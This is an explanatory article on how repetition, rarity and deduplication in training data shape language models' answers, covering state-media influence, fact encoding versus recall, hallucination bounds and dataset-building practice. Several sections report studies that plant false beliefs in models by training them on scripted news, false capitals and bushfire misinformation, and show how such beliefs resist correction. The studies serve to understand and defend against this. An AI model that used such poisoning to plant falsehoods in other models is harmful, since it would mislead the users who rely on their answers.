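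This is good evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, and that it does so more than other news on similar subjects. But a score of 80% measures only how often an answer was more favourable, so a small change in tone could count as much as a reversal. Some answers did reverse. For example, the original model called China autocratic, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted examples called it democratic. The study also didn't test whether the new position affected answers to indirect questions or work on practical tasks, so it measured the stance of direct answers rather than belief in a fuller sense.

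The study doesn't isolate repetition either. The researchers removed duplicates from both news collections and used the same number of articles from each. Scripted news differed from unscripted news in its claims, tone, source and standard phrases, any of which could explain the larger effect. Training for longer added more articles, but it didn't vary only how often a particular claim occurred.

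In studies 4 and 5, the researchers controlled the prompt's language, so they could show that it affects the answers. Nine annotators, who didn't know the original language, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer to be more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%. The obvious explanation is that the Chinese and English training data differ, but they differ in many ways besides state-coordinated text, including in the opinions of ordinary writers.

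Study 6 makes the same comparison across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. Where press freedom was lower, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. This is a correlation between countries that differ in many ways. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. Their case for the influence of state media as a whole is reasonable, but none of the studies separates the effects of repetition from those of content, tone or source.

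### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used simpler claims, which let them compare training on false statements with otherwise identical training on true ones. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained control models on the same sentences with the true capitals.

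The researchers then used the models' answers in a game with eight cards, each naming a city, including the true capital and the false one. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. Four of the questions have different answers for the true and false capitals. The program can tolerate one wrong answer, so the false capital wins only if at least two of those four answers favour it.

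The table gives results for four of the models. The direct test measures how often a model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one when completing a simple statement.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False card picked, true training | False card picked, false training | Game accuracy, true training | Game accuracy, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
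| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

Almost every direct test favoured the false capital, but the game rarely ended with it. The program's tolerance for errors explains only part of this gap. On individual questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the answer that fit the false capital 42.4% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after true training. Repeating a sentence a thousand times therefore changed how the model completed similar sentences much more than how it answered a different kind of question.

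False training also caused mistakes that didn't involve the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points, but it picked the false card only 10.3 points more often. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested models trained on fewer false statements. After 500 statements per country, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000, they preferred the false one in every case. This is unusually direct evidence about repetition because the number of statements doubled while their kind stayed the same, although their share of the data presumably rose too.

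The change in preference was more gradual than these results suggest. Let m be the average log-probability per token of the false capital minus that of the true one. The model's preference for the false capital is then

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

In the smallest model, some facts still passed the direct test after 500 statements. For these facts, m had risen from −18.4 to −0.15, and the preference for the false capital from about one in a hundred million to 0.46, just below the point at which the model would fail the test. For the facts that failed, m had reached 0.30, a preference of 0.57. A pass-or-fail test puts the two groups in opposite categories, although training had moved both by a similar amount. The facts that passed also accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which this model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

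### A false story without its number

The capital experiments used artificial sentences, so Tian and Rizoiu also studied real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

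The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Across three training runs, the models claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, and those prompts produced 13 of the 15 false claims. Only seven of the 15 gave the original figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so searching for 183 would have missed most of the false answers.

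To find out which part of the posts mattered, the researchers wrote new passages that paired each figure (24 or 183) with each description ("charges" or "arrests for arson"). Whether a model repeated the false story depended on the description, not the figure.

| Figure and description in the training passages | Answers that claimed arson arrests |
|---|---|
| 24, charges | 0% |
| 183, charges | 0% |
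| 24, arrests for arson | 58.3% |
| 183, arrests for arson | 66.7% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the effect of the description appeared in all three runs. The models had learned the relationship between the people and the fires separately from the number. Counting exact sentences in the training data or a model's output could therefore miss the part of a claim that the model has learned.

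False beliefs also affected simple decisions. The researchers asked how many people had faced charges and checked whether each answer was above 50 and above 100. As training continued, the number of answers giving exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The models rarely gave the exact number by then, but their answers were usually still too large. The posts caused only part of this, since models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions and often answered 133. Models trained on corrected posts made 48 wrong decisions.

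### Repeated wording, restatement and missing contradiction

Repetition of fixed wording is the weakest of the three explanations for a false belief. Models can memorise a fact sheet or biography without being able to use much of it, and even a thousand short statements about each capital had a limited effect on the game. Varied restatement better explains how a claim influences answers to indirect questions and performance on practical tasks. The evidence for it is incomplete because, in the fact-sheet experiments, there was also more of the varied text.

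A lack of contrary text matters as well. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on the same number of documents for every claim, yet some beliefs were much weaker than others. Models generally kept false claims about events from after their original training data ended, which that data could not contradict. They were much more likely to give up claims that conflicted with basic science or history. But the claims also differed in plausibility. Some of the invented news seemed likely to the model before it was trained on these documents, while a false law of gravity conflicts with much else a model has learned.

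Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and continued training them on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. After 2,048 updates, the false capital appeared in 146 of 165 completions, up from 121. Training other models on true statements about the same countries suppressed the false answers.

Contradicting the false statements didn't always repair the models completely. In one set of experiments, the false statements had replaced the true ones during the original training. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests, but their accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never trained on the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction. The corrected models picked the false card in only 25 of 825 games, so their low score doesn't show that they still treated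 the falsehoods as true. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost unrelated to the truth. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

All three explanations apply to state media. Governments repeat standard phrases, many outlets restate them, and censorship removes contrary text. Repetition and censorship can give a false answer the same share of the documents on a question. Suppose 90 documents give the true answer and 10 give a false one, with nothing to distinguish their sources. Publishing another 90 false documents raises the false answer's share from 10% to about 53% (100 of 190), and so does removing 81 of the true ones (10 of 19).

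The training loss is therefore lowest at the same probability in both cases. But the false claim occurs 100 times in one case and 10 in the other, so a model that hasn't fully learned either answer might respond differently. None of these studies compares two such datasets, so they don't show how much repetition adds when the ratio of true to false documents stays the same.

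## Whether rare facts are missing or hard to recall

By counting documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answer questions about rare facts poorly, and many researchers concluded that the models had never learned those facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a rare fact causes few updates to the parameters, and later updates from common text often overwrite them.

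They also describe how a model could retain a fact after training but fail to produce it when answering. Many decoding methods discard all but the most likely tokens, for example keeping only those that together make up 90% of the probability. If a model gives the right name a probability of 3% and several wrong names higher probabilities, such a method may discard the right name every time.

A model that can't produce a fact needs a better way to retrieve it if the fact is stored, and more training data or a larger size if it isn't. How often a fact appears in the training data may have little influence on whether a large model stores it and much more on how easily the model can produce it.

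### Testing encoding and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. An automated pipeline using Gemini 2.5 Pro picked facts from the opening paragraphs of articles, wrote ten questions about each one, and used web searches to discard questions with more than one answer. The researchers then checked the most doubtful facts by hand and removed 43.

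One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test encoding. In the first, the model receives the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and has to continue it. In the second, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished last sentence.

Four questions test recall without providing the article's text. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and the other in conversational language. The other two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

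Each model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if the model passed either of the two encoding tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four recall questions. They ran the recall questions with and without "thinking", the text a model writes before its answer. They always tested encoding without thinking, to make it harder for a model to work out the answer from other facts.

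| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%.

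### Popular and rare facts

To see whether rarity affects encoding or recall, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones it had encoded. The difference in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points in frontier models.

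Recall accounts for most of the gap between popular and rare facts in Gemini 3 Pro. Multiplying its encoding and recall rates shows that it both encoded and recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones, a difference of 24 points. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones but still recalled them less reliably, the difference would have been about 21 points.

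Rarity still has a strong relative effect on encoding. The model failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an 11-fold difference. Among encoded facts, recall failed only 2.4 times as often for rare facts as for popular ones. The encoding gap looks small in percentage points because nearly all facts in both groups pass the encoding test.

The older explanation, that rare facts are missing from the model, may have been right for older and smaller models. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters encoded popular facts more often than rare ones, by a much wider margin than the frontier models did. Across the Gemma family, the share of facts a model failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

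In Calderon and colleagues' results, larger Gemma models seem to both store more facts and get better at recalling them. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled without thinking rose from about 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at reaching them. Recall failures did make up a larger share of all facts in the larger models, but mainly because those models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

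### What thinking recovers

The results with thinking are the best evidence that the missing answers were in the models. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. It also helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

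Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so one is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself. For instance, the model might first write down what it can recall of a band's early history, which would recreate some of the article's context.

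The first explanation doesn't fit the models trained to think, because thinking made their eight answers more consistently correct. It may fit the Gemma models, which were prompted to think but not trained to. Thinking made these models more likely to give at least one correct answer but less likely to answer correctly every time.

Inference is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. The questions don't need several steps of reasoning, and the gains were mostly on encoded facts, which favours retrieval. But a model that has encoded one fact about a band has probably encoded others, so inference should also work better on encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and prefer retrieval as the simpler explanation.

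Models can also store a fact but fail to produce it when the question is reversed. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reversed ones for 74%. In multiple-choice form, however, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. These results count against the view, common in earlier research on this "reversal curse", that models learn a fact in only one direction. A model that can pick out the band from four names must have stored something that links it to the bassist, unless it ruled out the other options, which is possible for some questions.

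### How much of the gap comes from the test

The definitions of encoding and recall would produce a gap even if all the questions were equally hard. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one test out of two, but as recalled only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would score 1 − 0.1² = 99% on encoding and 0.9⁴ = 66% on recall, which is close to the results for the frontier models.

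The same effect could enlarge the difference between popular and rare facts. If the chance of passing each test were 93% for popular facts and 77% for rare ones, the encoding scores would be about 99.5% and 95%, but the recall scores would be 75% and 35%. The gap would be about five points in encoding and 40 points in recall, even though no fact would be harder to recall than to complete.

A model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the definitions must explain less than these figures suggest. Even without the strictest requirement, GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded. When Calderon and colleagues required correct answers to all four questions, the failures rose to about 35%. In roughly half of these failures, GPT-5 passed both direct questions and failed only when the question was reversed.

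The encoding test may also overstate how many facts models have encoded, because the article's text could help a model guess. A passage about a Scottish band formed in Glasgow in 1985 narrows down the possible names. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts tested, so a weak model can't guess most answers from the text. A stronger model may be much better at guessing. Running the same test on articles written after a model's training data ended would show how much guessing contributes.

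They attribute the recall failures to differences between the question and the text in which the model learned the fact. This doesn't fit well with their finding that, across 104 statistical tests, questions worded much like the article did no better or worse than conversational ones. If the explanation is right, the models must depend more on the surrounding text and the order of the names than on the exact wording of the question.

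The finding that models encode rare facts is also limited to Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by page visits between February 2023 and June 2025, not by how often each fact occurred in training. These measures can differ because many other websites may have copied a page that few people visit. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia when they choose training data, so facts on its least visited pages may still be better represented than facts from a local newspaper. Calderon and colleagues describe the facts they tested as relatively prominent and expect that counting occurrences directly would show stronger effects of rarity.

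### Counts from open training data

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models on English Wikipedia alone and labelled the people, places and other entities in every passage, including indirect mentions. For example, in an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, "the team" is labelled as the Buffalo Bills, which has a separate label from the city of Buffalo. The researchers could therefore count the passages that mention both the subject and the answer of any question.

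This count predicted the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters better than page visits or separate counts for the subject or the answer, as it did for models trained on more than Wikipedia. The 1-billion-parameter model answered 66% of questions correctly when the two entities often appeared together, but only 7.4% overall, because most of the questions were about rare facts. Increasing the size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts with at least 100 shared passages and made little difference to the rest. Because Calderon and colleagues sorted facts by page visits, a weaker predictor, they may have classed some well-documented facts as rare, which would make the effect of rarity look smaller than it is.

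Frequency didn't fully determine what the models learned. Gottesman and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly. Between tests, the model learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 passages and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. Both learning and forgetting were more common among frequent facts.

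A model can only forget facts it has learned, and it learns frequent facts more often, which helps explain why frequent facts are forgotten. "Forgotten" here means only that the model no longer answered correctly. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that it might still have completed the fact in its original passage. Some of the rare facts counted as learned may have been lucky guesses, because one correct answer was enough and questions about a country or religion have few likely answers. Each count also covers less than a fifth of a pass through the data, so a fact in the rarest group may have appeared in other passages earlier.

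How passages refer to the entities may explain some of the variation. Among facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, the model was more often right when a larger proportion of the passages named both entities instead of using phrases such as "the 47th president". This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether it is causal by replacing indirect mentions with names. If it is, a model may learn less about a person from a hundred passages that say "he" than from a smaller number that give the name.

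Frequency also affected how easily a false prompt could change the model's answer. Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and checked whether the model then completed the same sentence with "Rome". The model was more likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. It was also more likely to do so for facts on which its answers had switched between right and wrong during training. These results suggest that facts are stored more or less strongly, rather than being either stored or missing.

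### Frequent names and reliance on memory

A different test found no such relationship with frequency. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked whether models reason better about familiar subjects when the text they are given contains everything they need. They took 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made fictitious versions by replacing the names, numbers and dates. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the fictitious versions.

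The training data of one of the models, OLMo-3-7B-Think, can be searched. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the names in each excerpt occurred in that data and compared the average count with the model's loss of accuracy on the fictitious version. If frequent exposure made the model rely more on memory, excerpts whose names appeared more often should have shown larger losses. The correlation was −0.103, with a 95% interval from −0.252 to 0.028, so there was no clear relationship.

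This is weak evidence against an effect of frequency, and Tighidet and colleagues say that it doesn't rule one out. All the topics were famous, so the excerpts may not have differed enough in familiarity. The average also counts names separately, whereas Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer was the better predictor. A name can have a high count even if the model hasn't often seen the facts in the excerpt.

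The test measures how well models reason with a supplied text, rather than what they recall. When the models got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, they gave the true answer from the original article in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. They did better with familiar material, but rarely by copying a remembered answer. How often a name appears could therefore affect whether a model recalls a fact, yet be a poor guide to how well it reasons with a text that supplies that fact.

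### Why models may make errors on arbitrary facts

Other errors occur because the training data never contained the fact, so no method of recall can produce it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a lower limit on how often a model will state such falsehoods. They assume ideal training data, with independent documents and no factual errors, and consider only arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

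The first step is to estimate how many facts are missing from the data. Suppose each document states one fact, and fact i appears in a random document with probability p_i. After n training documents, the chance that the next document states a fact that hasn't appeared before is, on average,

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n.

This is called the missing mass. The average proportion of training documents whose fact appears in no other document is

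Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1).

The two sums are almost equal when each fact is unlikely, because their terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p_i. The proportion of facts seen once, which we can count, therefore estimates the proportion of new documents that would state an unseen fact. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

The second step depends on calibration, which means that the probabilities a model gives to statements match, on average, how often such statements occur. If 20% of new documents would state an unseen birthday, a calibrated model has to generate unseen birthdays about 20% of the time. With no information about which dates are right and 365 equally likely dates, it would get only about one in 365 correct, so false birthdays would make up almost 20% of its output.

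*Innovation* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this result. True statements must be a tiny fraction of the plausible statements the model hasn't seen. Unseen facts must also be regular enough that the model has no good reason to prefer some of them over others. The limit then holds up to a margin of error, which shrinks as the number of possible unseen statements grows. Unless the facts are also assumed to have fairly regular probabilities, the margin grows with the size of the training data, and for a large enough dataset the limit no longer rules anything out.

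Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that respond to prompts. Their version doesn't depend on next-word prediction or the transformer architecture, and it covers models that reason or search for information. In a talk about their work, Vempala calls it "entirely theoretical". He also argues that later training makes matters worse when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

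A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. If it repeated only birthdays from its training data and otherwise declined to answer, it would state no false ones, but its probabilities would no longer match the distribution of real documents. The limit therefore applies most directly to base models, since pretraining pushes their probabilities towards that distribution. It applies less directly to the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, which had been further trained to answer questions.

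### Whether the two findings conflict

The argument links errors to facts seen only once, but it is compatible with the evidence that models encode most rare facts. Those once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many others are missing from the data. A model could recall every once-seen birthday perfectly and still reach the predicted error rate through errors on birthdays it had never seen. In Feldman's theory, by contrast, once-seen examples matter because failing to fit them lowers accuracy on new data.

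Most of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test probably occurred several times in training, since other websites copy and restate Wikipedia. Kalai and Vempala's argument gives no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong. GPT-5 had encoded about a third of the facts but failed to recall them. These failures are therefore a separate source of error from the one Kalai and Vempala describe. Their theory gives a minimum error rate, so a higher rate doesn't contradict it.

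The results with thinking fit both accounts. Thinking can help a model recall a birthday it has stored, but it can't supply one that was neither in the training data nor inferable from it. Thinking did recover a small share of the facts classed as unencoded, but the models may have inferred these, or the encoding tests may have missed them.

The two would conflict if a calibrated base model had a clearly lower error rate on arbitrary facts than predicted from the share of those facts seen only once in training. Testing this would require counting every statement of each fact in the training data, including paraphrases and indirect mentions. Gottesman and colleagues' labelled dataset comes close to making this test possible, but we can't tell from page visits whether a model saw a fact once, a hundred times or never.

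## Whether data builders should correct for frequency

Suppose a web crawl contains 100 pages that answer the same question. Ninety are copies of one wrong page, and the other ten are correct pages by different writers. Deduplication leaves one wrong page and ten correct ones. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the pages, a model that minimises training loss assigns the correct answer a probability of 10% before deduplication and about 91% after it.

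If 90 people had instead written the wrong answer in their own words, the ratio would still be 90 to 10 after deduplication. Removing copies can also leave the correct answer outnumbered. If the data had 90 copies of one correct page and 10 independently written wrong pages, deduplication would leave one correct page and 10 wrong ones.

Data builders can leave frequencies as they find them, flatten them, or treat the number of copies as a sign of quality. Many combine these policies. For example, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 cut their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they wanted little repetition overall, and they wanted the remaining repetition to be concentrated in high-quality text.

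### What a program recognises as a copy

Exact copies are easy to find. For near-duplicates, most builders use MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap in short word sequences. With five-word sequences, the similarity s is the number of distinct sequences found in both documents divided by the number found in either.

Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the program computes a short list of numbers for each document and divides the list into groups. Two documents match if all the numbers in at least one group agree. With 14 groups of eight numbers, the probability of a match is

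1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which is 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85.

If one word in the middle of a 100-word page is changed, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.90, and the program will almost certainly match them. Changing every tenth word lowers the similarity to about 0.32 and the chance of a match to about 0.1%. The program would therefore keep 90 paraphrases of a false claim as separate documents.

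### The case for removing duplicates

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four standard datasets for repeated text. Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in the news dataset RealNews, even after the builders of both had removed some copies. One 61-word passage about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4. Much of the repeated text came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in their cities and dates, so its frequency reflected how websites generate pages rather than how many people believed or valued what it said.

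Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 tokens or more. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and measured the share of the output that belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.93% for the original C4, 0.19% for the version without near-duplicate documents, and 0.14% for the version without repeated strings.

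Less copying didn't make the models worse at predicting other text. On Wikipedia articles, removing repeated strings from the training data lowered perplexity by almost three points, although the model trained on fewer tokens. The models trained on deduplicated data did worse only on test passages with near-duplicates in the original training data, which the model trained on that data could partly remember.

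Overlap between training and test data also distorts measures of progress. About 14% of the RealNews validation articles had a near-duplicate in the training set. Transformer-XL, an older language model, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the rest. Models trained on repeated text therefore score better on a test set full of the same repeats. That may explain why small models in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had a higher test loss after training on deduplicated C4, since the test text came from C4 without deduplication.

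Repetition can also damage what a model learns from the rest of its data. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small sample of the same kind of text. When that sample was 0.1% of the total and was repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model predicted new text almost as badly as a 340-million-parameter one.

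Repeating a larger sample a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny sample very many times. Every run had the same amount of unique text, so a shortage of new text can't explain why the damage peaked in between. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a medium-sized sample is small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. The damage was greatest at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which supports this explanation.

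Repeated data reduced the models' ability to copy from the text in front of them more than their general ability to predict text. In a test on a paragraph repeated 11 times, models trained with only 3% repeated data did as badly as ordinary models a third of their size. On general text, they did at worst as badly as ordinary models about 15% smaller.

These are strong reasons to remove heavy, accidental repetition, but the experiments don't show that every repeat is harmful. The repeated sample was no better than the rest of the data, so repeating it offered the models no benefit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) refines the finding by measuring the effect of going over a whole dataset several times. It treats repeated tokens as still reducing the part of the loss that comes from having too little data, but also adding a penalty for overfitting. The penalty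 grows faster than the number of repeats, and it's steeper for larger models and smaller datasets. A builder who repeats a good source has to weigh this penalty against the source's value.

### When removing every copy makes the data worse

Lee and colleagues reported no disadvantages of deduplication, but they said they hadn't investigated its negative effects. They said question answering from memory might suffer. A few years later, the builders of a much larger dataset found a different problem.

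Common Crawl is a public archive that takes a new snapshot of the web every few months, so it often contains the same page many times. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, began with 96 snapshots, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They deduplicated across all the snapshots, working from newest to oldest and removing anything that had already appeared, which left 4 trillion tokens. They then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, drawn either from the deduplicated data or from the data with all its duplicates. The models trained on deduplicated data did little better on average across eight benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

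Penedo and colleagues then looked at one of the oldest snapshots, from 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 10% of its text, or 31 billion tokens. They trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated within the snapshot alone. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

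The order of removal explains this result. A page in the 2013 snapshot was kept only if no later snapshot contained anything similar, so the pages left were ones that had since disappeared. Good pages tend to stay online and get archived again, while many junk pages appear only once. Suppose 1,000 good pages each appear in 40 snapshots and 4,000 junk pages each appear in one. Removing duplicates within each snapshot leaves 40,000 good documents and 4,000 junk ones, so junk makes up 9% of the data. Removing them across all snapshots leaves 1,000 good documents and the same 4,000 junk ones, so junk makes up 80%.

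When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got better models. Milder ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address or one copy of each line, all gave worse results. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

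Penedo and colleagues' tests probably understate the harm done by the duplicates they kept. They simulated an extreme case in which 100 identical snapshots make up a dataset of 20 trillion tokens. A sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each page an average of 1.75 times, but a model trained on the full dataset would see each page 100 times. They described this as a basic difficulty in measuring the effect of duplicates.

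Their own comparisons also show that deduplicating across snapshots doesn't have to produce poor data. FineWeb with each snapshot deduplicated separately only matched RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset whose builders had removed duplicates much more aggressively. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes removing near-duplicates and repeated strings, and dealing with web addresses that recur across snapshots. Deduplicating across snapshots raises the share of text that appears only once, and the harm depends on how much junk the filters have left in that text. Penedo and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering out low-quality text may suit this part of the data better than deduplication.

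### Using the number of copies as a sign of quality

FineWeb2, a later dataset covering more than 1,000 languages, was fully deduplicated, with a way to put some copies back. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), its builders removed near-duplicates across all snapshots within each language and recorded how many copies each remaining document originally had. In tests on nine languages, this generally improved the models, though the gains varied widely.

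The builders then used their quality filters to check how text quality varied with the number of copies. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both single-copy documents and the most heavily copied ones. Documents with a moderate number of copies passed most often. Most other languages they checked had a similar pattern, although the best number of copies depended on dataset size.

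In a step they call rehydration, the builders repeated documents according to these removal rates. Documents with the number of copies that passed the filters most often appear ten times. Those with a removal rate above the average appear once, and the rest fall in between. With a straight line between the two ends, the number of repeats would be

1 + 9 × (g − f)/(g − f_min),

where f is the removal rate for documents with a given number of copies, g is the average rate and f_min is the lowest. If the average were 60% and the lowest 40%, documents with a rate of 50% would appear about five or six times. Rehydration improved the models in general, including those for languages in which deduplication alone had made little difference.

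This uses frequency more carefully than leaving the data as found, because a document's weight rises and then falls as its copies accumulate. *FineWeb2* criticises an earlier scheme that repeated documents more often the more copies they had, up to ten times for those with over 1,000. It argues that documents with that many copies are generally of lower quality and should appear less often.

But the filters measure the form of a text, such as how often words recur, how long the words are and whether lines end in punctuation. In the opening example, if pages with 90 copies tend to pass such filters, the wrong page could appear ten times and the ten unique correct pages once each, making the ratio 10 to 10. A page's survival on the web and its tidy formatting may be good evidence that it is worth reading, but they're much weaker evidence about which of two well-written pages is right. The benchmarks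 in these studies don't test disputed claims separately, so a higher average score doesn't settle that question either.

### Ways to give rare data more weight

Deduplication reduces the weight of common text. Other methods directly raise the weight of rare examples. Researchers have developed most of these methods for image classifiers, where they can count the members of each class.

Suppose a training set has 990 photographs of one species and 10 of another. A builder can resample, either by showing the network each rare photograph 99 times as often or by leaving out 980 of the common ones. Loss weighting instead keeps the photographs at their original frequencies and multiplies the loss on each rare one by 99. If training works as intended, both methods give the two species equal influence.

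Score adjustment can leave training unchanged and correct the network's scores afterwards. If f_y is the network's score for class y and π_y is that class's share of the training data, the adjusted score is

f_y − τ log π_y,

where τ sets the strength of the correction. At τ = 1, this divides each class's probability by its share of the data and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a photograph a 90% chance of being the common species and 10% of being the rare one. Dividing by the shares gives 0.90/0.99 = 0.91 and 0.10/0.01 = 10, so the rare species now has a probability of about 92%.

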